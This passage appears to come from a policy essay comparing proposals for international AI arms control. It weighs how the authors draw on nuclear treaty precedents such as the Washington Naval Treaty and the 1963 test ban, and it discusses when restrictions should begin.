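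Finke also uses history differently from Scher and colleagues. Finke surveyed the exit rules of eight earlier agreements, including START I, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, but did not include any of the four accords. None of the eight stated what would show that its purpose had been achieved and the whole treaty could end. Finke ranks precedent last among the criteria for a good condition for relaxing a cap, behind how well the condition tracks the danger, how much sovereignty it preserves and how easily the parties can tell that they have met it. Scher and colleagues give precedents for their articles but warn that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

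The same precedent can also support opposite lessons. Finke would drop the right of early withdrawal if no outside country could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. But Downs and colleagues found more violations of that treaty than of any other major arms agreement.

Hatz argues that researchers also use nuclear history for purposes that need some common ground with AI but not a close likeness. This answers critics who say that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help, since it has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes unpredictably. Some researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, some use nuclear history as a warning, and some use it to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. Discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. By that standard, the low ratings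 of the training clause are useful, even though they give a negotiator little to copy.

The proposals also differ on timing. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures as a starting point. Scher and colleagues fear that waiting will let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. As a compromise, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows. The four-clause accord would suit the first stage, though even that may be ambitious. McGuire told the panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship can support.

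Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 test ban as a precedent for working within the limits of verification. It is an awkward example for a plan that must reach its last stage, since countries took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban, which is still not in force.
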